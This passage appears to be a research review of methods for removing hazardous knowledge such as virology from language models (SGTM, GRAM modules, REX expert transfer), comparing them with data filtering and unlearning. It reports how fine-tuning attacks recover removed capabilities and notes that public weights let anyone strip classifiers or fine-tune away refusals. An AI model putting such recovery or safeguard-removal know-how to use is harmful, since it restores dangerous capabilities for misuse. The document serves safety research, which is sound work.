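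1. The developer reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that pass information between positions in the text.)
2. On text with the label "unwanted", the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
3. On text with the label "wanted", the network predicts with the reserved weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to manage without them.
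4. On text without a clear label, the network trains normally and any weight can change.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

If $\theta_f$ stands for the reserved weights and $\theta_r$ for the rest, the update on unwanted text is

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f} L, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r$$

The original version of gradient routing blocked the training signal as it passed back through parts of the network. This also disturbed the updates to earlier layers, and it still let unwanted text change some weights outside the reserved part. When training on unwanted text, SGTM calculates every update as usual, then discards those for weights outside the reserved part.

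SGTM's main attraction is that it tolerates missing labels. In one experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its Spanish while leaving some of the Spanish text unlabelled. A filter lets unlabelled text through, and even a little of it made the filtered model much better at Spanish. As the share of unlabelled Spanish grew, SGTM's ability to remove Spanish declined more slowly than the filter's.

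This is probably because the labelled text gives the reserved weights a head start. Once they predict Spanish fairly well, the error on the next Spanish sentence is small, so there is less pressure on the other weights to learn it. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, which supports this explanation. To check whether deletion had done more than make Spanish words improbable, the researchers also applied a simple correction to the final scores, which could raise those probabilities again, before measuring the loss.

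A second experiment gives the most direct estimate of how much easier a capability is to restore when developers wait until after pretraining to remove it. The researchers trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, tried to remove biology in several ways, and counted how many tokens of biology text it took to bring the loss back to that of an ordinary model. It took 13 million tokens after unlearning with RMU, 85 million with a filter that removed only biology articles, and 92 million with a filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM also took 92 million.

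The filtered models thus needed about seven times as much text as the unlearned one. Together with the two larger filtering experiments, this suggests that restoring a capability takes roughly ten times as much training if developers act early, at least compared with the unlearning methods in those experiments. The comparison leaves out newer methods such as MCU with CIR, which might narrow the gap.

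SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6% in the Wikipedia experiment, and the network trained on stories was worse at English with SGTM than with filtering.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. The work came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small groups of extra neurons to each layer, one group per sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the ordinary part of the layer and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the added modules, the output for an input $h$ is

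$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

When the network trains on virology text, it uses its ordinary weights and the virology module together. Every batch updates the module, but only some batches update the ordinary weights. On general text, every batch updates the ordinary weights, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on so that the network works equally well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or keep it for users who need it.

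The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the main experiment, the ordinary weights learned from half of the sensitive batches. Raising that share makes the full model better at virology, but more virology knowledge remains after the module is removed.

To measure the results, Roland and colleagues ask how far into its training an ordinary model reached the same loss. If $s(\ell)$ is the training step at which the ordinary model's loss fell to $\ell$, the compute ratio of a model $M$ is

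$$\text{CR}(M) = \frac{s(\ell_M)}{s(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

A model with a ratio of 1 is as good as the fully trained ordinary model, and one with a ratio of 0.5 is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training.

#### Comparison with filtering and unlearning

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. The training data included 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module made GRAM about as bad at that module's subject as a model that had never trained on it, while general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. Producing five combinations of subjects took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM.

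Entropy maximisation, the unlearning method that pushes a model towards uniform guesses, also made the loss on sensitive text high, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly reversed this effect. The filtered models and GRAM resisted the same attack much better.

That attack was small, however. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many tokens in their attack, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the capability even from filtered models. Pretraining on filtered data and then training a separate adapter for each sensitive subject is simpler than GRAM and did about as well here.

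GRAM's modules worked well together when several subjects were turned on at once, whereas combining adapters generally made performance worse. Four modules therefore give 16 usable versions of one model.

GRAM's other advantage appeared when the labels were removed from half of the training data. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled text as general text. On the subjects they were supposed to lack, both ended with a compute ratio of 0.85, close to that of the ordinary model. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module on and ended at 0.60 after deletion, which is substantially lower but still leaves a good deal of the capability. The labels were also removed at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in unusual terms, and the modules might absorb those less well.

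#### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, the compute ratio on deleted subjects fell as the models grew, and fine-tuning restored less. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on virology is mostly progress in general English, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model gains more from virology itself and so loses more without it.

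Part of the improved resistance comes from the test's design, because the attack used the same number of tokens at every model size and so was much smaller relative to the training of the largest models. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

The compute ratio compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size, and Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms larger models remain better at the deleted subjects. Absolute ability is what matters to someone planning to misuse a model. Suppose the ratio falls from 0.6 in a small model to 0.2 in a large one that has a hundred times as many weights and is trained on a hundred times as much text, which takes about 10,000 times as much computation. The large model has fallen further behind its ordinary counterpart, but its loss on virology still corresponds to about 3,300 times as much training computation as the small model's.

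These experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task. They also left out post-training, which might strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

GRAM and SGTM require a new pretraining run. Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to get a similar separation in models that had already learned the unwanted knowledge (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, October 2026). They used mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts, for example 8 out of 256.

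Jin and colleagues' method, REX, finds the experts in each layer that the model uses most for hazardous text relative to general text. It adds copies of these experts and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, and the model processes general text without them. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and other text elsewhere. REX then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

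The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, answered correctly. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions, excluding the life sciences.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| The same RMU, without new experts | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| New experts cut out, no RMU | 62.9 | not reported |
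| New experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| As above, but fine-tuned with the new experts attached and then cut again | 32.4 | 42.8 |

The headline result, 42.8%, applies to a developer who does all the fine-tuning before release, while the new experts are still in the model to absorb any biology knowledge that returns. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the relevant figure for them is 63.0%.

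That figure is almost exactly the score before the RMU step. Fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU and left the effect of cutting out the experts in place. The same happened with biology in a second model, Intern-S2, where the scores were 64.3% before RMU and 64.6% after fine-tuning. Part of RMU's effect survived in a third model, Gemma 4, and on the cybersecurity questions.

The transfer of knowledge was therefore durable but only partial. After the experts were removed, the Qwen model still had about 65% of its original margin over guessing. Putting the experts back into the final model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they clearly held a lot of biology knowledge, but so did the remaining weights. Jin and colleagues also found that removing the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 made almost no difference, so the choice of experts mattered.

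Fine-tuning on text that contained no life science raised the final Qwen model's score by 31 points, whereas unrelated text did not improve O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The models and the fine-tuning data were different, and instructions may revive test-taking skills that Wikipedia text does not. But we would expect this result if knowledge that has already spread through a network is hard to gather into one place again.

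### Safeguards and restricted access

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories already apply basic data filtering. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as the usual safeguard for biological models and cite Evo 2, a genome model whose training data exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

For general-purpose models, companies rely heavily on controls around the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes training models to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers to screen inputs and outputs, and acknowledges that neither changes the knowledge in the weights. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. It cites the cost of changing how it trains large models and warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method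 to separate cleanly.

Companies also decide who may use which model. Roland and colleagues describe vetting and staged access as common but crude, because a user gets either all of a model's capabilities or a weaker model. These controls suit a company that keeps the weights on its own computers. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove a classifier or fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

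This reliance on outside controls could mean that developers cannot remove capabilities, but it is equally consistent with developers choosing to keep capabilities that some users need, even if they had a perfect method of removal. A laboratory working on vaccines may need the virology that a company wants to keep from the public, and the company can serve both with one model if it leaves the knowledge in and varies the safeguards.
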